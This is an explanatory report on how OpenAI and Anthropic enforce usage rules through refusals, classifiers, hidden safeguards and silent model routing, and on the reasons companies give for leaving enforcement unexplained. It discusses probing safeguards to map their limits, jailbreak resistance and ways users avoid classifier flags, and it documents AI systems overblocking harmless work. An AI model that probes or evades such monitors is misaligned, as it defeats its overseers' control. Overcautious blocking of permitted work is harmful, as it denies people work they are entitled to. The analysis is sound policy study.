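# Hidden enforcement in AI services: why companies leave moderation decisions unexplained, and what this does to trust

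## How AI services enforce their rules and what users see

Companies that offer AI models to the public, such as OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Anthropic (Claude), publish rules on how people may use those models. Enforcement is any action a company takes to make users follow the rules, from refusing one request to closing an account. Software does most of the enforcement, usually within seconds and in a conversation that only one person is reading. That person may get a clear explanation, a vague one, or no sign that anything happened.

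OpenAI and Anthropic both use several layers of enforcement. In describing its preparations for the model GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI listed refusals trained into the model, separate automated monitors, and "offline detection and threat disruption". Anthropic similarly lists access controls, safety training, real-time monitors and offline monitoring. These layers respond to different things, and users see different things on screen depending on which one acts.

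A developer might ask a model to attack a server and report whether an intruder could get in. Security professionals routinely do this with the owner's permission, a practice called penetration testing, but an actual intruder might ask in the same words. Anthropic classifies penetration testing as "high-risk dual use" and says the legitimate case differs from the harmful one in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". The model usually can't check either, because it has only the text of the request and whatever the developer chooses to add.

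Several overlapping layers can act on this request. A monitor may stop it before the model writes anything, and the developer's account history may change how strictly the model treats her.

### The model and its instructions

The innermost layer is the model's training. The company trains the model to decline certain kinds of request, and the wording and context of a request trigger this learned tendency. No person or separate program consults a list or makes the decision. The model writes a refusal, which is an answer that openly declines all or part of what the user wanted.

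OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* includes a request similar to the developer's. A user asks for a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) for a published vulnerability in React, a common tool for building web pages. GPT-5.5 declines and instead offers a version scanner and rules for searching logs. The user sees this refusal as ordinary prose. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, the API (the interface through which software uses a model) also returns a refusal that the model itself writes as a standard text response, with no code to mark it.

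Such refusals seldom mention a company rule. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and used another model to classify the 3,200 responses. Its classifications of the reasons for refusing matched human labels in 72 of 77 test cases. Of the refusals, 70% gave an ethical reason, 23% gave none, and 6% pointed to a policy or guideline. Nine in ten were explicit; in the rest, the reader had to infer that the model had not done the task. These results suggest that a developer whose request is refused is more likely to see a moral judgement than a reference to a company rule. They don't show how often models refuse penetration-testing requests, because all the prompts in the study were harmful.

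Companies also steer a model with a system prompt, which is text placed before the conversation that the user does not normally see. It could, for example, restrict help with security testing to users who show they are authorised. The model would then ask the developer about permission, or refuse, and the developer could not tell whether training or the system prompt was the cause. Anthropic publishes system prompts, so users can read them. OpenAI has committed never to use system messages in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity. That commitment limits what the hidden text may do, but it does not let users see the text.

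Many people use a model through another firm's product, and that firm writes its own instructions for the model. In its *Model Spec* (2025), a published standard for model behaviour, OpenAI encourages these firms to follow its principles but does not require them to. It directs users who want a "transparent experience" to its own products.

### Classifiers and routing

A classifier is a separate automated system that reads requests or answers and flags those that appear to break a rule. Anthropic describes its classifiers as smaller AI systems that detect when someone asks the main model for restricted help, or when the model produces harmful output. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says they also cover memory, files, web search results and content from connected services. A stray line in a server log could therefore trigger a block even if a developer's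 question was harmless.

The classifier decides whether to block a request, but people set its sensitivity. For its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic sorted security requests into prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. It aimed to block all prohibited requests and, until it could better identify trustworthy users, high-risk dual-use requests as well, including the developer's test. It also blocked a large fraction of low-risk requests and some benign ones as a "safety margin", which it had made wider than for previous models. In *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, Anthropic warns that even people doing routine security work should expect frequent interruptions. Some false positives, which are permitted requests that a classifier flags by mistake, are therefore an expected result of the chosen sensitivity rather than a malfunction.

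Both companies deal with the ambiguity by verifying users. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, approved security professionals are blocked less often. In OpenAI's React example, a verified user who sends the same prompt gets the exploit, with files and test commands. If that user then asks GPT-5.5 to try it on a live server, the model declines again and offers a defensive check. A more permissive model, reserved for a smaller group, carries out the attack.

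In OpenAI's example, the model may refuse an ordinary user's request, or the classifier may step in. If the classifier steps in, the user sees "This chat was flagged for possible cybersecurity risk", with advice to rephrase and a link to the verification programme. OpenAI's help page for GPT-5.6 gives newer wording. The user first reads that the request "requires additional safety checks, which can take extra time". If the check finds the answer unsafe to provide, the user then sees "This content can't be shown". Neither message names a rule, and OpenAI adds that such a notice does not by itself mean it has found a violation.

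An interruption is more disruptive when the model is working through a long task on its own. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), users of ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex may have to review a flagged action, whereas a task run through the API stops.

When a request to a Claude model is refused, the software that sent it gets a structured message. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that the response has HTTP status 200, the code for success, and a field called stop_reason with the value "refusal". It also includes a category, such as "cyber", and a short explanation, though both are empty when the refusal fits no named category. Because the status code indicates success, a program that checks only for errors will miss the refusal. A classifier can also stop an answer partway through, and Anthropic tells developers to discard the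 unfinished text. Developers now get more information than in September 2025, when Anthropic sent only the stop reason and left any explanation to them. People using an app still see only what its developer chooses to display.

A company can also route a request, which means sending it to a model other than the one the user chose. A fallback is routing to a less capable model because a classifier flagged the request. In Anthropic's own apps, a flagged penetration-testing request to Claude Opus 5.5 goes to the older Opus 4.8, and the user sees a notice and a label naming the model that answered. On the API, customers must turn on fallback. The response then includes the model's name and a marker at the handover. For about an hour afterwards, requests in the same conversation may go straight to the weaker model without that marker, so developers have to check the model name or the usage record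 to notice.

When OpenAI began testing model routing for sensitive and emotional conversations, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active "when asked", in a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025). Users with no reason to ask would not find out that way.

### Checks on the account, and suspension

Some enforcement depends on what an account has done over days or weeks. If OpenAI's systems detect many risky-looking requests from one account, they may run the additional checks on everything it sends to certain GPT-5.6 models. A week of server tests could therefore slow down responses to the developer's questions about holiday plans. The checks are temporary, but new flags extend them and OpenAI gives no fixed duration. The consequence could be larger in Codex, where Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, reported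 that repeated flags could send all of an account's requests to a less capable model until the user obtained verification or the restriction lapsed.

An account's standing can also change how the model behaves. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra discloses that the company trained the model to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users "flagged as potentially high risk". The overview does not mention notifying those users. Without notice, a flagged developer could be refused a request that the model would fulfil for a colleague with a clean account, and the refusal might not explain why.

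According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company may temporarily revoke a business customer's access to its most capable cyber models when suspicious activity passes a threshold. Requests then return an error with the code cyber_policy. If the business gives OpenAI a separate identifier for each end user, OpenAI can cut off only the person concerned, after human review and warnings. Otherwise, the whole organisation can lose access because of one developer's test.

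Suspension is the last enforcement step. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* allows the company to warn a user, or to throttle, limit, suspend or terminate access, if it suspects a violation. An Anthropic help page lists repeated violations, sign-up from an unsupported country and breaches of the terms of service as grounds for a ban. Banned users can still log in, and they find an appeal form when they do. Anthropic's Safeguards team reviews appeals, but the company does not say on that page whether a person or an automated system makes the original decision.

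### Four questions about visibility

A user can know that a block occurred and still have no idea what to do about it. Four questions separate the kinds of knowledge involved:

1. Does the company tell the user that something happened?
2. Does it tell the user which rule it applied?
3. Does it tell the user what conduct triggered the action?
4. Does it give the user a way to contest the decision?

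A service gives notice when it tells a user only that it has taken enforcement action. It gives a statement of reasons when it also explains which rule it applied, what conduct it acted on, and how the user can contest the decision.

The developer with the server will usually learn that something happened, because she sees a refusal, a banner or a model label. She learns at most the subject area of the rule, such as "cyber". She already knew that her request concerned hacking, and she needs to know whether the problem was the exploit, the live target or the missing proof of permission. It is even harder for her to identify the conduct that triggered the rule, because the classifier may have reacted to her sentence or to a file, and none of the messages quoted above identifies the passage. To contest the decision, she can use OpenAI's thumbs-down button, which does not immediately lift account-level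 checks, or write to a support address about repeated mistakes. She can generally make a formal appeal only after she has lost access.

All four questions are about an individual case, but companies often answer a more general question. A general disclosure, such as a policy page or a system card (the document a company publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards), may establish that a safeguard exists. When OpenAI launched its verification programme, it warned that its safeguards might affect people doing security work. A developer who read the warning still could not tell whether the safeguards had affected the answer she received.

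A company can publicly disclose a safeguard and still choose not to tell users when it affects them. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 described a safeguard that limited the model's effectiveness and was "not visible to the user", while the company openly announced its cybersecurity and biology fallbacks. The hidden safeguard covered requests about developing advanced AI models.

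Anthropic deliberately designed the safeguard to work without notifying users. After an outcry, Willison recorded, it promised to make the fallback visible every time. Other cases are failures of notification. A warning email may land in a spam folder. OpenAI rerouted some Codex users before it had built the alerts for them. A user in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* quoted the company as writing, "We plan to add notifications". In another thread, *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o*, a ChatGPT user complained that a system message attributed an answer to GPT-5 while the menu still showed GPT-4o.

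Users who receive no alert can't tell whether the company hasn't built one yet or has decided against it. A software fix can repair a label, but concealment ends only when the company changes its policy. The two cases can also overlap, since a company that starts rerouting people before it can notify them has at least decided that the notice can wait.

Social media moderation produces similar disputes, but other people can often help uncover what happened. Followers may have read a post before moderators removed it, and an author who suspects that a platform is hiding her posts can look for them from a friend's account. Most AI conversations are private, with one human reader. If a safeguard weakens an answer, the stronger version may never have existed, so there may be no copy to compare it with. A colleague could send the same request, but models vary their answers, so a single better reply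 would not show whether a safeguard or chance had weakened the first one.

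## Why companies withhold explanations

A short message would remove much of this doubt, and AI companies already send one for some kinds of enforcement.

A company can withhold how it detects violations, which rule it applied, or the fact that it acted at all. Hiding the action harms the user most. A developer who knows that a classifier stopped her penetration test can apply for verification or use another tool, but if she unknowingly receives a weakened test, she may conclude that her server is safe. A reason that easily justifies hiding a detection threshold may therefore be far from enough to justify hiding the action.

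Social media companies faced this problem earlier. In 2018, a group of organisations, advocates and academics launched the Santa Clara Principles, guidelines for content moderation. *I Don't Have Faith in the Developers to Use My Feedback* (2026) summarises them as requiring platforms to tell users when they remove or restrict content, state which rule the user broke and how it applies, and offer a fair way to appeal. A platform could meet these requirements without revealing how it found the content.

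The evidence on why companies withhold explanations is uneven. Anthropic has publicly given two reasons, probing and speed of release. Other reasons come from *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025), which draws on workshops held in 2022 with 33 people who moderate, study or report on social media. Of the participants then employed by major technology companies, only one agreed to be named. The participants' accounts apply to AI services by analogy, though much of the moderation process is similar. Legal limits and fear of liability are mostly inferred as reasons, and claims of harsher commercial motives come from critics.

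### Probing

Anthropic cited the risk of probing, in which people send many varied requests to learn a safeguard's limits, when it explained why it had hidden the Claude Fable 5 safeguard on AI development. Willison (2026) reproduced the company's June 2026 statement in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*: "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust". The company added that making them robust takes time, whereas it could aim a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release it quickly "with very few false positives".

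Someone testing a safeguard learns from each notice that a particular request set it off, and with enough notices can work out where its limits are. A company that expects this needs a safety margin like the one Anthropic set for cybersecurity, which covers some harmless requests, so that someone who finds a weak spot is still some way from anything dangerous. If nobody outside the company can see when the safeguard acts, the company can do without most of that margin. The argument for withholding notices is therefore partly about sparing innocent users, which makes it more serious than a wish to keep attackers guessing.

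Attackers adapt to detection. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026), a study with 43 experts on protecting people from online abuse, describes an arms race between scammers and the systems that detect them. Safeguards can also catch harmless questions. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade, though the same question soon got a normal answer.

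The size of the benefit from secrecy is harder to judge. Anthropic's early data, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, showed a fallback in fewer than 5% of Fable sessions. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company had expected the hidden safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic. These figures cover different subjects and count different things, so the gap between them does not measure the benefit of secrecy. But when Anthropic gave up the secrecy, a spokesperson warned users to expect more false positives.

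Security engineers have long distrusted protections that work only while nobody understands them. *The Routledge Handbook of the Philosophy of Engineering* (2020) sets out the best-known version of this view, Kerckhoffs's principle: an encryption method should stay secure even if its design is public, as long as the key is secret. *Design Principles*, a set of teaching slides from the University of Texas at Dallas, extends this to software in general. A knowledgeable user can defeat a program whose security depends on the user's ignorance.

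The principle doesn't fully fit a classifier. A classifier has no key that engineers can replace after a leak, and it will always make some mistakes that a patient attacker can find, so some secrecy about how it works is reasonable. CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, has published a similar view, that obscurity "actually works in many cases" but vendors should not depend on it as their primary protection.

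By Anthropic's account, this safeguard relied heavily on secrecy, since a visible version would have had to be more robust. The company had meanwhile built visible safeguards for cybersecurity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 concluded from internal and external testing that breaking them was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". Anthropic later reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, meaning a very serious way around the safeguards, for the successor model Fable 5.1. A company can evidently tell users about a block and still make the safeguard hard to beat, if it accepts more false alarms.

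*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay that tries to put Anthropic's case fairly before criticising it, asks why the company used visible safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, where misuse seems more dangerous, if silent ones resist attack better. One possible answer is that Anthropic knew better how to build a robust classifier for chemical and biological misuse, having already deployed such classifiers with all its recent frontier models. In that case, secrecy was a stopgap for a subject in which the company had less experience.

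The essay's other objection is that users can't report false positives they don't know about. Complaints about earlier, visible safeguards that blocked harmless work had helped Anthropic make those safeguards more precise. With a hidden safeguard, only Anthropic could have checked its promise of "very few" false positives, and the safeguard could have spread to new subjects without anyone outside the company noticing.

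It is also unclear whom the secrecy would have fooled. One reader of *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* argued that a foreign state would soon learn to recognise the weakened answers and treat them as refusals, so that only ordinary people stayed deceived. Another doubted this, because someone who has never seen the model do AI research at full strength has no basis for comparison. The second reader may well be right, but in that case an honest researcher caught by mistake would also have been unable to tell that the answers were weakened.

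Companies that hide enforcement also give up deterrence, because people who never learn they were caught have no reason to stop. A data scientist at Twitter told Blackwell that slow and inconsistent responses lead scammers to decide an attempt is "worth it".

The risk of probing is a good reason to keep thresholds, detection signals and often the exact passage that triggered a block private, but not to hide which rule was applied. Companies already publish their rules, and a prober who has just asked for an exploit learns almost nothing from being told that the block was for "cyber". The risk might justify hiding the enforcement itself while a company builds a sturdier safeguard, but Anthropic decided that even temporary hiding had been "the wrong tradeoff".

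### When people have to guess the rule

Researchers in strategic classification study how to judge people who change their behaviour to get a better result, including whether a secret rule works better than an open one. A bank that uses credit history to choose borrowers, for instance, may find applicants opening extra credit cards that have no bearing on whether they will repay. The bank could hide its criteria, but Hardt and colleagues, whose 2016 paper shaped the field, wrote, "Secrecy is not a robust solution to the problem". Information leaks, and outsiders can work out a rule from the decisions it produces.

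Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, quote that warning and put a number on it, which they call the price of opacity. Let *f* be the bank's rule and *g* an applicant's guess at it. Write err(*f*, *g*) for the share of applicants whom the bank misjudges when they adapt to the guess, and err(*f*, *f*) for the share it misjudges when they adapt to the real rule. Then:

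price of opacity = err(*f*, *g*) − err(*f*, *f*)

A positive price means that secrecy made the bank less accurate.

Secrecy can easily make a bank's decisions less accurate. A bank that expects applicants to polish their applications will raise the bar, so qualified people have to polish too, and if they don't know the rule, they may polish the wrong thing. In this model, everyone whose result changes because of a bad guess about the rule would have passed under an open rule and fails under a secret one. Some of them are unqualified, so failing them is an improvement, but their share of all applicants can't exceed the open rule's error rate, because passing them was an error. Suppose the open rule misjudges 5% of applicants and secrecy turns 12% of applicants from passes into failures. At most 5 of those 12 points are unqualified people, so at least 7 are qualified, and the bank's error rate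 rises by at least 2 points. In general, secrecy is certain to reduce accuracy when the affected share of applicants is more than twice the open rule's error rate.

Ghalme and colleagues tested this on 20,222 loan records from Prosper, a website where people lend to each other. They simulated applicants who studied other people's results, guessed the rule and adjusted details such as card use. Hiding the rule added about 9 percentage points of error when applicants had seen few results, and about 4 when each had seen 4,096. Roughly half of the qualified applicants who would have passed under an open rule failed when they had seen few results. One simulated applicant would have got her loan without changing anything. All but one of her contacts had been refused, so she altered her application and was refused too.

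The developer with the server could make the same mistake. If she doesn't know that proof of permission matters, she might cut her request down to the technical question and remove the details that made it look legitimate.

AI companies also adjust their classifiers often, and a later paper examines the effect of changing rules. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) modelled people who cannot see the current rule but know the earlier ones and respond to a weighted average of them. A number γ between 0 and 1 sets how slowly older rules fade from memory. In the worst case, secrecy multiplies the decision-maker's mistakes by about 1/(1 − γ), which is ten when γ is 0.9. In other settings, the factor is the number of different starting profiles that people can make look identical. The decision-maker keeps misreading people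 because they are still adapting to rules it has already dropped. These worst-case bounds apply to algorithms that use no randomness, and they assume that some fixed rule would judge everybody correctly. They show that secrecy can backfire badly, but not how often it does.

Keeping rules vague can sometimes discourage people from gaming them. In *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) studied an employee with two tasks who knows better than his employer which one is easier. If he isn't sure which task will earn more, he has less reason to neglect the hard one. They found conditions in which a vague incentive scheme works better than a clear one, but it also puts more risk on the employee. In an AI service, honest users would bear that risk along with everyone else.

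Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues (2024) found in *Bayesian Strategic Classification* that a decision-maker can truthfully reveal part of a rule, enough for qualified people to pass but too little for unqualified people to copy them. An employer might tell job candidates which topics the interview will cover without giving them the questions. Suppose passing is worth 1 to an unqualified applicant and disguising herself takes effort equivalent to 0.75. If she is sure the disguise will work, she gains 0.25. If partial information leaves her with only an even chance, her expected benefit falls to 0.5 and she would lose 0.25 on average by trying. Working out exactly how much to reveal can be computationally intractable, so a company would have to rely on judgement. It could still follow the same idea by telling the developer that unauthorised testing is the problem while keeping the threshold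 private.

None of these studies tests the secrecy that Anthropic defended in June. The loan applicants know whether they got the loan, even though they don't know the rule. A hidden safeguard also conceals the result, so neither the prober nor the honest user can learn from it. The research therefore weakens the case for hiding rules but does little to change the case for hiding enforcement, which still depends on the arguments about mistakes and deterrence.

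### Scale and cost

When software blocks a request in under a second, nobody records a reason. A classifier typically gives each request a score, and the company blocks those above a threshold. Suppose a developer's request scores 0.93 and the threshold is 0.90. The company can't tell from the score alone which part of her request put it over the threshold. To find out, someone would have to read her conversation and make a judgement, which might still be wrong.

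If an AI service had human reviewers write a personal explanation for every blocked message, the explanations would probably be rushed and unreliable. Blackwell describes contract moderators on social media who review hundreds of items a day and have seconds for each decision. Her participants also complained that company leaders put too little money into user safety.

But a company usually knows which classifier flagged the request, not just the score. If it runs separate classifiers for cybersecurity and biology, that already identifies the subject. Anthropic returns a refusal category to developers automatically, and adding a link to the relevant rule would cost almost nothing per message. A language model could also write a longer explanation cheaply, but a fluent explanation may not match what produced the score. An accurate category would help the developer more than a confident wrong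 reason, which would lead her to fix the wrong thing.

Unexplained removals can also lead to repeat violations. Casey Fiesler, a researcher at the University of Colorado Boulder who took part in Blackwell's workshops, described TikTok users who appeal a removal and learn only whether the decision stands. They still don't know what they did wrong, so they can't avoid doing it again. *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit* (2025) cites earlier research in which users who received explanations for removals became less likely to break the rules later, and suggests that openness could eventually make moderation cheaper. The savings are conjecture, and explanations won't reform a determined attacker, but the idea is reasonable for the many people who break a rule by accident.

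Cost can justify not explaining in detail what triggered a minor block, but not hiding the block or its category, since software can report both automatically. Cost is also a weaker justification when the penalty is more severe. A blocked message may waste a minute, but a closed account can cut someone off from months of work, so explaining the closure is worth some of a reviewer's time.

### Legal limits

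Sometimes an explanation would harm somebody else, most clearly in child protection. Platforms compare uploaded images with digital fingerprints of known abuse material, as Kelley and colleagues explain, and in the United States they report what they find to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. The centre received more than 20 million reports in 2024. If a company told an uploader which image had matched, he would learn something about the database's contents. If it told him about the report, he might destroy evidence before the police arrived.

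Other investigations carry the same danger, and a court can order a company to keep a police request secret. Privacy may also limit what a company can disclose, particularly to third parties. A full explanation sent to the administrator of a business account could reveal what an employee typed, and an explanation that quotes a complaint could identify the person who complained.

These arguments follow from how such cases work. Anthropic did not mention any of them in its June statement, and they would not have helped much, because requests about training AI models seldom involve a child or a police inquiry, and the developer's test involved neither. Privacy also cannot justify hiding the developer's own words from her.

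Even in a criminal case, the law may require less secrecy than a company would like. A person will notice that their account has been closed, so the company can hide only the report, the evidence and perhaps the true reason. The legal justification for hiding these ends when the secrecy order expires or the investigation is over. A government's informal request for discretion is a weaker justification, because without a legal order the company is choosing to stay silent, and users have a particular interest in knowing when a government has asked for a restriction. Some laws require companies to explain their decisions, with exceptions for cases like these.

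### Liability and disputed reasons

A precise reason gives the user something to dispute. If a company tells the developer that she tried to attack a server without permission, she can send the contract that gave her permission, but if the company says only that she violated its policies, she has to guess what to rebut.

A company lawyer might well prefer the vaguer message because the accusation could be false and could damage the developer's standing with her employer. A detailed explanation might also become evidence in a lawsuit, or cause trouble if the company later found different grounds for its decision. This motive is plausible but undocumented, and a company that kept quiet for fear of being sued would have little reason to say so.

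The fear justifies careful wording. OpenAI's notice about a "possible cybersecurity risk" accuses nobody, and the company could add the relevant rule without changing that. Staff can also keep their internal discussions and legal advice private.

Avoiding all disputes is a bad aim, because disputes are one way a company finds its false positives. A product manager at Meta told Blackwell that people need not agree with every decision but "have to respect the process". Another participant warned that users who don't expect fair outcomes from a process will undermine it. A developer will probably not respect a process that doesn't tell her enough about the accusation to respond to it.

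### Speed of release

Dianne Na Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research and labs, told Goldman that the company knew Fable 5 would block some harmless requests at first, but wanted to make the model available "as soon as we could". Anthropic also wrote that it had put robustness and coverage first "in order to launch Fable more quickly", and would improve precision afterwards.

This approach has some merit. Releasing a model with a crude safeguard may give most people access months earlier, and anyone the safeguard blocks can still use the older model. How generous a restricted release looks depends on whether people compare it with an unrestricted release or with no release at all.

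Anthropic already had notices for cybersecurity and biology, however, and within two days of the launch it was extending them to the hidden safeguard, as Willison recorded. The slow part was building a classifier that would still work once people could see it acting. For the hidden safeguard, then, the argument about speed was the same concern about probing, with the added pressure of a deadline.

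A company that needs to launch quickly may be justified in sending bare notices at first and adding fuller reasons a few weeks later. That justification is temporary, so the company should publish the date by which it will add the fuller reasons.

### Divided teams

Sometimes nobody decides to withhold an explanation. One team builds the classifier, another designs the app, and a third answers complaints but can't see which classifier triggered the action. A support agent who sends the developer a vague reply may not have the information to explain the decision.

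Blackwell lists "organizational silos" among the problems her participants described, along with burnout and the loss of knowledge when experienced staff leave. A designer at a games company said that better detection often does nothing to convince users that decisions have improved, so a company has to work on both detection and user perception. If safety engineers are responsible for missed violations but nobody is responsible for confusing messages, the messages are likely to stay confusing. OpenAI rerouted Codex users before it had built the alerts, which would fit this pattern, although the company did not blame a division between teams.

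Companies often leave moderation decisions unexplained because their departments' systems aren't connected, but this rarely justifies the silence. A developer is a customer of the whole company and can't be expected to know which department has her answer. Connecting the systems may take a while, and a company can fairly ask for that time.

### Commercial interest

Some commercial secrecy is ordinary. Cohen and colleagues note that credit-scoring firms keep their formulas private as trade secrets, and an AI company that has spent heavily on a classifier has similar grounds for not publishing it. Secrecy protects the classifier's design, but a competitor gains very little from learning that the company blocked one customer's request under a rule it has already published.

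Vague rules can also be good for business. Blackwell concludes that platforms hope to attract as many customers as possible, so they avoid firm principles and write general policies that staff struggle to apply. When a company doesn't explain a decision, it may be partly because it has no clear rule to cite.

Critics of the Fable 5 safeguard suspected an anticompetitive motive. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, told his followers that the episode strengthened the argument that AI safety is "hype to justify monopolistic behavior", Goldman reported. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own AI research while sabotaging others who tried to use it the same way. Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public just over a week before the launch. The timing is suggestive at most, and the critics were inferring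 a motive.

Anthropic's documented reason was safety, because it feared speeding up developers who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. In the same passage, it noted that its terms already forbade using Claude to develop competing models. The safety and competitive motives are compatible, and outsiders can't tell how much each one mattered.

Anthropic had announced the commercial restriction in its terms, so it needed a separate reason to enforce it invisibly. Interconnects made the same distinction. It described Anthropic's openly announced filters as frustrating but "definitely within its power", and attributed the damage to the hidden one. Commercial interest can't justify the secrecy, because customers have a commercial interest too. They are paying for a particular model and can't judge whether it is worth the price if the company secretly gives them less.

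### The most that each reason can justify

The table sets each reason beside its source and the most it can justify withholding.

| Reason | Where it comes from | The most it can justify withholding |
|---|---|---|
| Probing | Anthropic's June 2026 statement; practitioners in Blackwell | Thresholds, detection signals and often the triggering passage; the fact of enforcement only briefly, if ever |
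| Scale and cost | Practitioners on underinvestment; otherwise inferred | A detailed account of what triggered a minor block |
| Legal limits | Inferred from child protection and police work | Reports, evidence and sometimes the true reason, while a legal duty of secrecy lasts |
| Liability | Inferred | Unproven accusations, legal advice and internal discussions |
| Speed of release | Anthropic's statements | Fuller reasons, for a short period after launch |
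| Divided teams | Practitioners in Blackwell | Nothing, beyond the time needed to connect the systems |
| Commercial interest | Trade secrecy in Cohen and colleagues; otherwise critics | The design of the detection system |

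## Moving a request to a different model

Routing a request to a different model is easier to hide than refusing it, because the user still gets an answer. The developer testing her server would notice a refusal, but a test written by a weaker model can look much like one written by a stronger model, so she finds out about the switch only if the company has built a way to show her.

### How a switch happens

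When a classifier scores a request above the threshold for a subject such as cyberattacks, the service stops the chosen model from answering and sends the conversation to a second model. The app then displays the second model's reply, with or without a label naming that model. The switch works equally well without the label, so a company can release the switch first and add the label months later.

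The company also decides how long the switch lasts. ChatGPT's 2025 routing applied to one message at a time. In Anthropic's apps, the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user changes it back, and Codex could reroute everything an account sent. A one-message switch affects the user least, but it is also the hardest to notice because the usual model writes the next reply.

### ChatGPT's safety routing

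In September 2025, ChatGPT users noticed that some replies came from models they had not selected. The Decoder reported that users had identified a variant, gpt-5-chat-safety. One user documented the switch, and others got similar results. A second variant, gpt-5-a-t-mini, seemed to answer prompts that might be asking for something illegal.

OpenAI had announced earlier that month that it would route conversations showing "acute distress" to a different model. Nick Turley's later statement, which Willison (2025) reproduced, covered "sensitive and emotional topics" more generally. The Decoder cited a user's technical review, which found that the router also rerouted harmless personal messages and questions about the model's own persona or awareness.

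OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) described sending sensitive parts of conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. The replacement was therefore not necessarily a weaker model. Turley likewise presented the change as a way to handle such messages "with extra care". Users objected that the new model was stricter and colder, and that they hadn't chosen it.

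Turley's promise that ChatGPT would name the active model "when asked" was a poor substitute for a label. The router assessed each message separately, so the answer to "Which model is this?" might not apply to the earlier reply that had made the user suspicious. The question could even cause a switch if the router classified it as a question about the model's persona.

Paying subscribers were the angriest. In *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, Nield quoted one who called the model menu "basically UI theater". Nield also noted that users could not turn the routing off. In the forum thread *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, a subscriber wrote that OpenAI's support staff had attributed the switching to a safety-routing test, but still suspected a bug that the staff didn't know about.

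GPT-4o, the model many of these users wanted back, is no longer in ChatGPT. OpenAI scheduled its removal for 13 February 2026, according to the company's *Model Release Notes*.

### GPT-5.2 in the Codex logs

The next dispute concerned programmers. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, and the model's system card listed "routing some high-risk traffic to a less capable model" among its defences against attackers. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), which OpenAI posted the same day, mentioned automated monitors but not the rerouting.

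A week later, a Pro subscriber wrote in the discussion *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026) that Codex had worked normally all morning, then became much slower and had a "very different feeling". He turned on detailed logging and found that the model was listed in the completed response as "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11".

The log came from OpenAI's own service, so it was good evidence of a substitution, but it did not include a reason. According to an OpenAI explanation that a user pasted into the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, the company's cybersecurity checks were rerouting people, who could verify their identity to regain the newer model. OpenAI planned to add notices that would link to the verification page. Some users also blamed a bug for wrongly flagging people. OpenAI's phrase "some high-risk traffic" does not indicate how many people the rerouting affected,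 and the launch post contains no estimate.

By April, according to Vaughan, Codex showed rerouted users a notice, and they could confirm the switch from the model name in the logs. But the false positives continued. Programmers reported being flagged while rearranging a user interface or speeding up a machine-learning model for a competition, and OpenAI staff told one of them that the report would help tune the classifier.

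Vaughan suggested describing a project's defensive purpose in the instructions file that Codex reads, or choosing a smaller model less likely to trigger the check. Neither is a good remedy, because an attacker can also claim that the work is defensive, and choosing a smaller model gives the user the kind of downgrade she was trying to avoid.

Some switches have no known cause. In *GPT-5.5 thinking silently routed to 5.4 for 8 days*, a ChatGPT user complained that since 29 April every response had come from GPT-5.4, on every device and in every new chat, although the menu showed GPT-5.5. After more than a week and an escalated support case, the user still didn't know whether this was an account-wide safety measure or an ordinary fault.

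### A delay instead of a switch

For GPT-5.6, released in mid-2026, OpenAI's default is to have users wait during an additional safety check, then continue the chosen model's answer if it passes. A user who doesn't want to wait may get a button to retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model that doesn't use the additional check. The user then decides whether to change models, and OpenAI states that Codex "will not silently switch models through this control".

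The last three words limit the promise to the retry button. They don't rule out a switch by another mechanism, although the help page describes none.

OpenAI also planned to apply its account-level checks across ChatGPT and Codex, so work that looked risky in one could slow down every request in the other. The newer message gives users less information about the reason than the one it replaces, because it no longer mentions cybersecurity or biological safety.

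OpenAI wrote these rules for GPT-5.6, and its later products also use other methods. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to apply stricter refusals to flagged users. This doesn't involve switching models, so a programmer who checked the logs would see the right model name and no sign of the restriction. The specialist cyber models on the API return an error instead of an answer from a substitute model, and a customer who loses access can wait seven days or ask OpenAI to restore it sooner. An error is more disruptive than a weaker answer, but it lets the customer know that the model they paid for didn't answer.

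### Anthropic's visible fallback

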